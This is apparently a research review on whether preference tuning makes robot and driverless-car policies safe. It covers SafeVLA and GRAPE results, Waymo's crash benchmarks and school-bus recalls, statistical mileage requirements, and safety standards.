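In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot without using human preferences. They defined unsafe behavior and limited how much of it the robot could show on average. The robot had to find an object in a home with several rooms, pick one up, or do both. The researchers drew on 150,000 generated homes and deliberately included five kinds of hazard in training: tight corners, obstacles no longer in view, fragile objects close together, precariously placed objects such as a knife on a table edge, and dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.

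The researchers compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to improve only task performance, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts safety penalties from the reward. The cost in the table is the average number of penalty points per attempt.

| Task | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost | FLaRe: success | FLaRe: cost | FLaRe with penalty: success | FLaRe with penalty: cost |
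|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 86.5% | 1.9 | 82.2% | 12.4 | 75.0% | 4.8 |
| Pick up | 92.8% | 0.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 91.8% | 7.5 |
| Find and pick up | 63.7% | 8.1 or 9.0 | 60.5% | 43.4 | 45.0% | 18.2 |

Zhang and colleagues give both figures for the last task. Safety improved greatly without any loss of success, and the highest safety cost in any SafeVLA attempt was about one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's highest. But the limit was 20% of the safety cost FLaRe had reached, which is a relative target and not a judgement of how much harm is acceptable.

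The costs also measure severity poorly. A collision in a corner adds one point at every step, while knocking a knife off a table adds one point in total. A robot that pushes into a corner for ten steps therefore scores ten times worse than one that drops a knife near someone's foot. Even with the hazards written down, someone still has to decide how severe each one is.

With unfamiliar colours, lighting or materials, SafeVLA's average cost rose by 59% for finding objects, 138% for picking them up and 24% for doing both, but it stayed far below FLaRe's cost in ordinary conditions. When the researchers gave the robots tasks they could not complete, SafeVLA's cost averaged 2.2 and FLaRe's 71.7, because FLaRe kept bumping into things. There is much less evidence from physical robots. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated one pick-up task on a two-armed robot and found that it avoided obstacles as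 it had in simulation, but they give no failure rate.

In a later test, reported in *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) counted an attempt as successful only if the robot finished without a violation. By this standard, SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of attempts to find an object and 34% of attempts to find and pick one up. If its overall success rates were the same as before, roughly a third of its successes on the first task and almost half on the second included a violation.

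Tayal and Nambi's own method estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. If it can, training rewards only the task, and if not, training rewards only getting back to safety. Violation-free success rose to 68% and 49%. The method was also less affected by changed colours, which raised its cost only from 6.9 to 7.8 on a small wheeled robot in simulation, compared with a rise from 14.6 to 22.6 for SafeVLA. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains a robot model on safety costs that a video model predicts for the robot's future actions.

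### Robots tuned on preference pairs

The closest robot equivalent of DriveDPO is GRAPE. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, tuned OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters, on pairs of whole trajectories. No person ranked them:

1. The robot attempts each task many times.
2. A vision-language model divides the task into stages, and a language model writes a cost formula for each stage, covering things such as collisions and path length.
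3. A program scores each attempt on these costs, on whether it succeeded, and on how probable the policy itself considered it.
4. The best attempts become the preferred behaviours and the worst become the rejected ones. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, and the process repeats.

The researchers changed GRAPE's cost thresholds to produce versions that favoured safety, speed or completing the task. This makes GRAPE a good test of how far preferences can change a robot's behaviour.

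| Version | Collisions, real robot | Success, real robot | Collisions, simulation | Success, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.3% | 34.6% | 66.5% | 27.5% |
| Tuned for safety | 29.8% | 54.3% | 46.0% | 37.0% |
| Tuned for speed | 58.5% | 51.7% | 57.5% | 38.5% |
| Tuned for completion | 38.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 42.5% |

Tuning for safety cut collisions by 44% on the real robot and 31% in simulation, and also raised success. Tuning for speed raised success by about the same amount on the real robot but made collisions slightly more common than before tuning. In simulation, the speed version collided less than the untuned model, so a developer who tested only there would have expected fewer collisions on the real robot. The preferences shifted the policy between known goals, and it became safer on the real robot only when they favoured safety or completing the task.

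Even the safety version collided in about 30% of real attempts. That rate may be tolerable for an arm moving boxes on a table, but it does not show whether tuning can reach the far lower rates a car needs. GRAPE also did better in unfamiliar settings, such as those with new objects, scenes or instructions. Across familiar and unfamiliar tasks, it succeeded in 50.3% of real attempts, compared with 39.3% for DPO applied to single steps and 32.3% for imitation. However, these figures measure only task success, and a robot can knock something over and still complete its task.

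Newer work gets its preferences from other sources. *NeurRAFT* (2026) ranks a robot arm's planned movements by their measured distance from obstacles, to remove collisions that remain after imitation learning. *CHOP* (2026) uses human comparisons between the path a mobile robot took and other paths it could have taken. The annotators sometimes preferred an alternative to the human operator's choice. In real-world tests, the tuned robots kept further from obstacles and collided less.

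### Known hazards and missing ones

SafeVLA provides the most direct evidence on missing hazards. Zhang and colleagues repeated their training in simple one-room scenes without the five kinds of hazard, keeping the same limit on harm and the same training method. The average safety cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than FLaRe with a simple penalty. Success also fell from 86.5% to 64.5%, so the simpler rooms probably taught the robot less about navigation in general, and the missing hazards may not explain the whole increase in safety cost. Still, the limit did much less good when training seldom showed the robot what could cause harm.

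If a policy already contains the missing knowledge, preferences only need to bring it out. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested something close to this on robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. At positions where the robot had not already stalled, measured distance to obstacles distinguished a risky decision from a safe one 71% to 85% of the time. The policies' own scores did so only 48% to 65% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. At most 4% of risky decisions had a safe alternative that the policy had scored almost as highly, so small changes to the ranking would have prevented few collisions. The study did not tune the policies on preferences, so larger changes might have done more.

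*CHOP* gives a reason for more optimism. People notice dangers that no rule covers, so their comparisons can reveal some hazards as well as rank them. This works only for dangers visible in recorded scenes. Tayal and Nambi's method has a similar limit because it needs enough experience close to danger, which is hard to obtain when unsafe events are very rare.

In both fields, preferences have been most useful for choosing between risks that someone had already identified and measured, but the evidence for this is uneven. The aircraft case has measured risks, but only its small test compared results with and without an expert's preferences. The robot studies include comparison runs, but the harms were mostly minor and simulated. SafeVLA's test of missing hazards used no preferences. To test the claim directly, researchers could remove one hazard from the preference pairs used to tune a policy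 like GRAPE, leave everything else unchanged, and count how often the tuned robot ran into that hazard.

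## What road records show

Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven far enough to show how often one fleet's learned driving system seriously hurts someone on ordinary streets, which simulators and robot trials do not show. Over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes per million miles that caused a serious or fatal injury, compared with the human benchmark of 0.21. That is about 3 crashes, 95% fewer than the 58 that average drivers would have had over the same distance.

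| Type of crash | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

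The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to people outside the Waymo car. They leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a driver swerves around it and hits a wall, because police data on human drivers don't attribute such crashes to the untouched vehicle.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The benchmark starts with police crash reports from the counties where Waymo operates and official estimates of how far people drive there. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. The human rate of serious crashes varies greatly by location, with 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco.

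Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison because a Waymo car usually collides with a vehicle from outside the fleet. Across the United States, counting vehicles raises the human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles, so critics who overlook this difference make driverless cars look almost twice as bad as they are.

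Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because it assumes that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The human rate for serious crashes has no such correction, so that comparison probably slightly understates Waymo's advantage. But Waymo counts one of its own crashes as serious only if it can obtain a police report confirming it, so its total of three may be too low. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

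The benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars, so a driverless car could beat it and still drive worse than an alert person in a new car. Insurance data allow a comparison with newer cars. Waymo describes a study of 25 million driverless miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. There is no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how far they drive. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

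Waymo chose these methods and publishes the results itself, although it uses public crash reports and lets anyone download the data. An earlier version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles and found significantly fewer serious crashes than among human drivers. None of the 11 crash types it examined was significantly more common for Waymo.

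### Outside checks

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test cars from several companies, and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

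The result varied widely between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and different kinds of crash. The IIHS study also compares Waymo with driving across the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusts for the busy districts where its cars mostly drive.

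This check isn't fully independent. Waymo supplied the mileage and quotes an IIHS officer on its website under the heading of research partners, and the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test to these descriptions and found that they often leave out relevant facts. The model marked 46% of the crashes with a named police agency as not reportable because the text never mentioned the police. But even if gaps in the descriptions had caused the check to miss half of Waymo's reportable crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human one.

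About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an empty car, which has no occupants to injure. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as crashes with injuries. That is a good answer for the overall result, though empty cars may still make the injury figures look somewhat better.

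The road data also offer evidence on whether a car that brakes early gets hit from behind, which could not be settled with NAVSIM. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often. If cautious braking causes some rear-end crashes, other aspects of how these cars drive more than offset them.

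### The school buses

In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin then documented 19 similar cases. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), one car went past while a student was still in the road.

Waymo filed a recall in December with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to a software release of 20 August that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. Waymo's cars have features that keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, some cars that had slowed or stopped for a bus wrongly registered that they were blocking it,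 and drove on to clear its path while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Austin's school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of another in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students, then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the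 extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus, one of them following the Waymo car.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the fix had worked. NHTSA says most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and includes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.

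The regulator's statement shows that correcting one fault did not end the behaviour. It does not prove that the fix failed, because the period after the fix is several times longer than the two months before it, the fleet kept driving, and the January case had a different immediate cause.

Waymo's safety figures do not reflect its illegal passes of school buses, because none of them caused a collision. Even dozens of violations would be a small share of encounters, since Waymo's cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, according to a statement by its chief safety officer quoted in Education Week (2026). If each illegal pass carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a student, there would be about a 90% chance that a hundred passes would hit nobody. If a student had been killed, Waymo's total of serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and the headline reduction would have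 fallen from 95% to 93%.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo said it believed its November update made its cars better than people in this situation. That may be true, but a faulty software release can put the same mistake into 3,000 cars at once, while one driver's carelessness doesn't make other drivers careless. Software repairs can also reach every car, and Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days.

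Part of the fault was that the software prioritized clearing the way for the bus over waiting for the children. Preference data could correct that priority, since almost any rater who saw the flashing lights would prefer to wait. Collecting the relevant pairs in time would have been harder. The features that caused the failure were in the cars before August but had not yet caused it, so preference pairs collected earlier would probably have contained no examples of it.

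### Failures that the benchmark leaves out

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so problems there can't affect its figures. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because several had driven into active construction zones, and the company stopped freeway service across the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo also filed two recalls. The first was for closed freeway lanes, and it still had no remedy, though Waymo knew of no collisions there. The second was for junctions where a police officer directs traffic, and it followed a collision after something briefly hid the officer from the car.

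Flooding led to another recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads a Waymo car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. Like the construction zones, this is a situation that a car may not meet in millions of miles, and in which slowing down a little looks almost right.

A recorded crash can be just as hard to interpret. In January 2026 a student ran out from between queuing cars near a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo pointed to how much the car had slowed before the impact. NHTSA is asking how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time. In the benchmark, this is one minor-injury crash. Deciding whether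 17 mph was too fast beside a queue of parents takes the sort of judgement that human raters could contribute to training.

### What companies disclose about training

Road records bear directly on preference tuning only if the cars were trained with it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where it receives rewards and penalties for its actions. A second model, the Critic, searches recordings of real drives for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains on them, and tests the result in simulation before release.

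This description comes close to preference tuning with an automatic judge, though it doesn't mention people comparing trajectories. A flagged manoeuvre and its improved version would make a natural preference pair. But Waymo doesn't disclose whether it trains the model to prefer the improved version over the flagged one, as DPO does, or only to imitate the improved version. It also doesn't explain how the Critic learned to judge driving, which may have involved human ratings.

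Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists feedback from riders and communities among the ways the company finds things to improve. Engineers can learn of a problem from a complaint without using the complaint as a training label.

Waymo's research on preferences includes the rater dataset and VL-DPO. Slides from a 2025 talk by Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke, *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, also show a traffic simulation model that passes too close to a pedestrian before preference tuning and yields afterwards. If Waymo used this model to train its cars, preferences could affect their driving indirectly, but the slides don't show that it did.

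The Chinese carmaker Li Auto sells a vision-language-action model that drives under the owner's supervision. Its head of autonomous driving, Lang Xianpeng, said in a July 2025 interview that imitation had reached its limits and that the company had turned to reinforcement learning in simulation (42HOW, *LI Auto i8 Launches*). He did not mention human comparisons when explaining the change. TrajHF, which tuned a model on aggressive clips from Li Auto's data, therefore does not show that the company's customers drive with a preference-tuned model.

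Lang also gave accident figures. Li Auto's customers had an accident about every 600,000 kilometres when driving themselves and every 3.5 to 4 million kilometres with the assistance switched on. This roughly sixfold difference does not measure the system alone, because the driver was still there to intervene. With the system then in use, drivers intervened about once every 200 kilometres, or 17,500 times or more for each accident. Many of these interventions would have been for comfort, and some would have prevented a crash. Drivers can also choose when to switch the system on, and may do so mostly on easy roads.

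For most other driverless fleets, outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. The law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Teoh and colleagues note that Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage data. Their study includes 50 reportable crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox, but without mileage, readers can't tell whether either number is high. Cruise's programme closed after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

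### Why the record can't be credited to training

Even if Waymo turned out to have used DPO, its safety record would be weak evidence about DPO. The company credits many other factors. Its cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and radar, which can detect objects through heavy rain, and they carry detailed maps of every street they serve. They are also never drunk or on the phone, and Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit. These traits would prevent many serious crashes under almost any training method.

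Most importantly for this question, the public crash record does not show how safe Waymo's driving model is on its own, because a separate validation layer checks every trajectory the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer a hard backstop, and it serves the same purpose as the safety filters described earlier. Suppose the model alone would cause 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the same as average human drivers, and the backstop prevented 95% of them. The fleet's rate would be about 0.01. The rate would also be about 0.01 if the model alone caused 0.02, about a tenth as many as human drivers, and the backstop prevented half. Waymo has not published how often the layer steps in.

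Remote staff also make road records harder to interpret. They can help a car that is unsure what it is looking at, and Waymo says they have helped it expand safely. But a wrong answer from them can make matters worse, as it did in the January school-bus case. The driving model was also at fault, since it could not recognise the active signals by itself, but neither this kind of failure nor the good average is enough to judge its training.

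Waymo's architecture also differs from most preference-tuned models in the research literature, which are usually end-to-end networks with no independent check on their output. Waymo argues that a purely end-to-end system risks failures that nobody can explain. It also argues that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, so it uses them only to advise a faster system. Its record is good evidence that a car with learned driving software can be much safer than average human drivers, but it doesn't show that the same software would be safe without the layers around it.

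The record also pools all of Waymo's driverless miles across many versions of that software, which makes the comparison with people more reliable but hides differences between releases. The release that introduced the school-bus fault was in wide use for about two months. At the 2 million miles a week that NHTSA cited at the time, that comes to roughly 18 million miles, less than 7% of the total. Average human drivers would have had about four serious crashes over that distance, so even a release that doubled Waymo's rate of serious crashes would have been very unlikely to stand out.

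## What evidence would show that preference tuning is adequate

"Adequate" can mean two things for a preference-tuned car: that the whole system, including its sensors, safety filter and remote staff, is safe enough for the streets it drives on, or that the preference stage doesn't make severe errors more common. A car can meet either standard and fail the other. A strong safety filter can keep a fleet's crash rate low even though tuning made the driving model worse, and tuning can be harmless to a model that was already unfit for the road.

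| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The tuned car is safe enough | An upper bound on its rate of serious crashes that lies below the chosen limit | More serious crashes than a car at the limit would plausibly have |
| Tuning doesn't make severe errors more common | Tests of one model with and without the stage that rule out all but a small increase | A clear increase, overall or in one kind of hazard |

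Someone has to choose the limit. The examples here use 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's benchmark for average human drivers. A government could reasonably set the limit at the rate for sober, attentive drivers instead, but nobody has measured that rate.

### Miles without a crash

Suppose serious crashes happen independently, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which falls to 5% when

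$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ miles without a serious crash, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$ per mile. Showing that the rate is below 0.21 per million miles takes about 14 million miles without a serious crash, and showing that it is below 0.01 per million, the rate Waymo reports, takes about 300 million.

Deaths are rarer than serious injuries, so a higher death rate takes longer to rule out. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than American traffic in 2013, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years, and Kalra and Paddock knew of no fleet that large. At the 2025 American rate of 1.10, from NHTSA's *Early Estimates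 of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), the distance would be 272 million miles. At the national rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, reported in FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026*, it would be 294 million.

Fleets can now cover such distances. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, and Waymo alone has driven about 271 million driverless miles. But the calculation assumes that nobody dies in those miles and that the crash rate stays the same, which is doubtful if the software keeps changing.

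Requiring no serious crashes would also fail many good cars. Over 14.3 million miles, a car with half the human rate of serious crashes has a 22% chance of having none, and a car with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. A fairer test allows some crashes and raises the upper bound on the crash rate to account for them, from $3/n$ with no crashes to $4.74/n$ with one and $7.75/n$ with three. By this formula, Waymo's three serious crashes put the upper bound on its rate at about 0.029 per million miles, a seventh of the human benchmark.

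Showing that a car is dangerous takes far fewer miles than showing that it is safe. A car as safe as the average driver would have three or more serious crashes in its first million miles about once in 760 trials, so three such crashes would be strong evidence against it. A million miles without a serious crash would be weak evidence of safety, because the car's true crash rate could still be 14 times the average driver's.

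### Comparing two versions

Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is 20% below the human rate. After that many miles, a fleet that really was 20% better would have only a 50% chance of showing it. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about 12 billion at the human death rate for early 2026.

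These figures treat the human rate as exactly known. A developer comparing a tuned model with an untuned one has to estimate both rates, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. For the same 95% confidence and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each version needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$$

miles.

| Serious crashes per million miles | Miles needed for each version |
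|---|---|
| 0.21 against 0.42 | 88 million |
| 0.01 against 0.02 | 1.9 billion |
| 0.01 against 0.008 | 28 billion |

Even if tuning doubled the serious-crash rate of a very safe fleet, proving the increase on the road would take almost 4 billion miles of driving in total. A shorter trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show that tuning is harmless, because it may have had little chance of finding one. The developer has to state in advance how large an increase would be unacceptable, and then show that any increase is smaller than that.

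Retraining makes this evidence harder to collect, because the new model may behave differently from the one that drove the earlier miles. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, the pace NHTSA cited for Waymo in late 2025, takes about seven weeks to drive 14 million miles and almost three years to drive 300 million. If its developer releases a new model every two months, no single version will reach 300 million miles.

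Evidence from the old version still has some value if the developer can put an upper bound on how much worse the new version might be. Suppose the old version's rate is at most 0.029 per million miles, and a separate test shows that the new version's rate is at most 1.5 times the old one. The new rate is then at most about 0.043, roughly a fifth of the human benchmark. If both bounds have 95% confidence, the combined bound has at least 90%.

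But the allowance compounds. After five retrainings, each tested only against the previous version, the bound would be $0.029 \times 1.5^5$, or about 0.22, which is above the human benchmark. Testing every release against the same earlier version avoids this. It also means most of the comparison has to happen off the road, where developers can collect severe failures faster.

### Near-misses as a substitute for crashes

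The drivers in the 100-car study had about 380 near-crashes per million miles. If an untuned car had that same rate and a preference-tuned car had twice that rate, driving each about 49,000 miles would be enough to detect the difference.

Estimating serious crashes from near-misses assumes that tuning doesn't change the share of near-misses that become serious crashes. Tuning may change that share, because raters penalise close passes they can see. It could remove those and leave the cases in which the car never noticed a cyclist and never braked. If near-misses halve but the share that become serious crashes triples, serious crashes rise by 50%. Even for human drivers, the ratio of near-crashes to crashes differed widely between the 100-car and SHRP 2 studies.

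Minor crashes are also a doubtful substitute for serious ones. Waymo estimates that in about 41% of the vehicle collisions it reports, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph, so a count of all collisions depends heavily on scrapes.

A developer can check a substitute measure, such as near-misses, against earlier versions of the same system. If versions with more near-misses also had more severe crashes in simulation, the measure deserves some trust. It becomes less reliable once it is part of the training signal, because the model can then learn to reduce near-misses without reducing crashes.

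### Oversampling dangerous scenes

Another way to save miles is to simulate dangerous scenes far more often than they occur, then weight the results by their real frequency. If $f_s$ is how often scene type $s$ occurs per million miles and $q_s$ is the chance that it ends in a serious crash, then

$$\text{serious crashes per million miles} = \sum_s f_s\,q_s$$

Suppose a cyclist swerves into the car's path 100 times per million miles, and 20 of 100,000 simulated encounters end in a serious crash. These encounters would then cause $100 \times 0.0002 = 0.02$ serious crashes per million miles. A fleet would have to drive about a billion miles to have 20 such crashes on the road.

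The estimate depends on the frequency as much as on the simulator. If cyclists swerve 300 times per million miles, the contribution is 0.06. A wrong frequency can also reverse a comparison. Suppose tuning halves the crashes with cyclists, saving 0.01 per million miles, but raises the chance of a serious crash at certain roadworks from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Tuning then makes the car safer overall if it meets those roadworks 50 times per million miles, but more dangerous if it meets them 200 times.

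The sum leaves out any type of scene that nobody has thought of. Waymo's researchers searched 6.4 million miles of logs for difficult scenes. By the $3/n$ rule, a type of scene that never occurred in those logs could still occur about 0.47 times per million miles. If the car caused a serious crash every time, that type alone would cause more than twice as many serious crashes per mile as average human drivers have from all causes.

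### Replaying real crashes

Engineers can also reconstruct a real crash in a simulator, replace one of the drivers with the policy, and see whether the crash still happens. This tests the policy in a situation known to be dangerous, where the severity of the crash is on record. But the reconstruction has to get speeds and timing right, and the engineers have to guess how the other driver would have responded to a car that behaved differently.

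Crash records consist mostly of human failures. A driverless car avoids many drunk-driving crashes whether or not its developer used preference tuning, so replaying those crashes may not distinguish a tuned model from an untuned one. Human crash records also lack failures peculiar to software, such as Waymo's cars driving past school buses because the software wrongly registered the cars as being in the way. A policy that avoided 95% of reconstructed crashes might have only about 0.01 serious crashes per million miles from familiar causes, but its total rate would also include any crashes from new causes.

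Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and accelerated testing because test driving alone could not establish the safety of self-driving cars in time. They also warned that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale, and suggested pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence comes in.

### What safety standards ask

Car engineers already have a way to classify severity. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for failures in a vehicle's electronics, they rate each hazard on three scales.

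| Scale | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | E0: the situation is extremely unlikely | E4: the situation is common |
| Controllability | C0: people can generally avoid harm | C3: people can hardly avoid harm, if at all |

The ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are, from level A to level D, the strictest. A hazard rated S3, E4 and C3 gets level D, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one. A driverless car has nobody ready to take the wheel, so many of its hazards belong in C3.

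The scales are a poor fit for rare events in a large fleet. One driver would very rarely meet a situation that arises once in a million miles, so it would get a low exposure rating, and even a deadly hazard might need only level A. But a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would meet that situation about twice a week.

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, but if preference tuning teaches a car to pass cyclists too closely, every component may be working as designed. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, in which the intended function is itself inadequate. It requires developers to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios they know about and to search for those they don't. ISO/PAS 8800 applies a similar approach to AI, including its training data. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, with independent assessment and indicators that show the developer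 when one of its claims no longer holds, but it doesn't set a crash rate that every car must meet.

A UN forum approved rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. They require audited safety management, credible tests and monitoring after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules also require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, though Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. A meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, likewise describes an approach that relies more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

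Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to apply the idea of a "competent and careful" driver, provided they explain their choice. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) would require them to document the limitations of every simulation toolchain. This would be useful for preference-tuned cars, since most of the evidence for them comes from simulators.

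The UN rules have two versions with different legal effects. The version for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The United States, Canada and China voted for the other version, which provides no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then decides how much to adopt and must explain in writing why if it cannot adopt the rules. European Union type-approval rules already supplement tests of fully automated vehicles with manufacturers' documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

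Congress has considered a similar requirement in the SELF DRIVE Act. FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026) reports that the draft would require a safety case covering crash avoidance and the treatment of pedestrians and cyclists. It would also make companies report mileage every quarter, so outsiders could calculate crash rates for fleets other than Waymo's. Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) reports that manufacturers would certify their own systems, and that the bill had passed a subcommittee 12 to 11 and was awaiting the full committee in May.

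A separate House bill would require evidence that driverless trucks are at least as safe as trucks with human drivers. The trucks would also have to be able to recognise school buses, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. The federal government is also working on rules for how driverless cars behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The possible topics of an October NHTSA paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), include safety cases, remote assistance and work zones.

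### A learned preference in a safety case

A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "this car is safe enough for Phoenix", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Preference data can help specify what the car should do. If 99% of raters prefer a car that waits for a stopped school bus, that is good evidence that waiting is the right requirement. The developer still needs tests to show that the tuned car waits, including some in which another vehicle hides the bus's flashing lights.

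If a developer uses preference data as part of the specification, an assessor needs to know who the raters were, what instructions they had and how often they agreed. The developer could also label each preference pair with the ISO severity class of the harm the rejected behaviour would cause. The DPO loss would not use these labels, but they would show how many pairs involve each level of harm. If only a dozen of 50,000 pairs involved possible deaths, the safety case would need other evidence of how the car handles deadly hazards.

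The safety case also has to include tests of manoeuvres outside the preference data, because tuning changes the whole model and can make it worse at those manoeuvres.

### A test that could settle the question

The following test would address both meanings of "adequate":

1. Train one model by imitation and make two copies. Tune one on preferences. Give the other the same amount of extra training on the same scenes, but with the original objective. Repeat this with several random seeds.
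2. Before tuning, have people outside the training team choose a set of rare scenes and keep them secret. Include some hazards that the preference pairs cover and some that they don't.
3. Run both models in closed loop, with traffic that reacts to them. Run every scene once with the safety filter on and once with it off.
4. Record who was hit and at what speed, and report the results by severity and type of hazard. List the scenes that tuning repaired and those it made worse.
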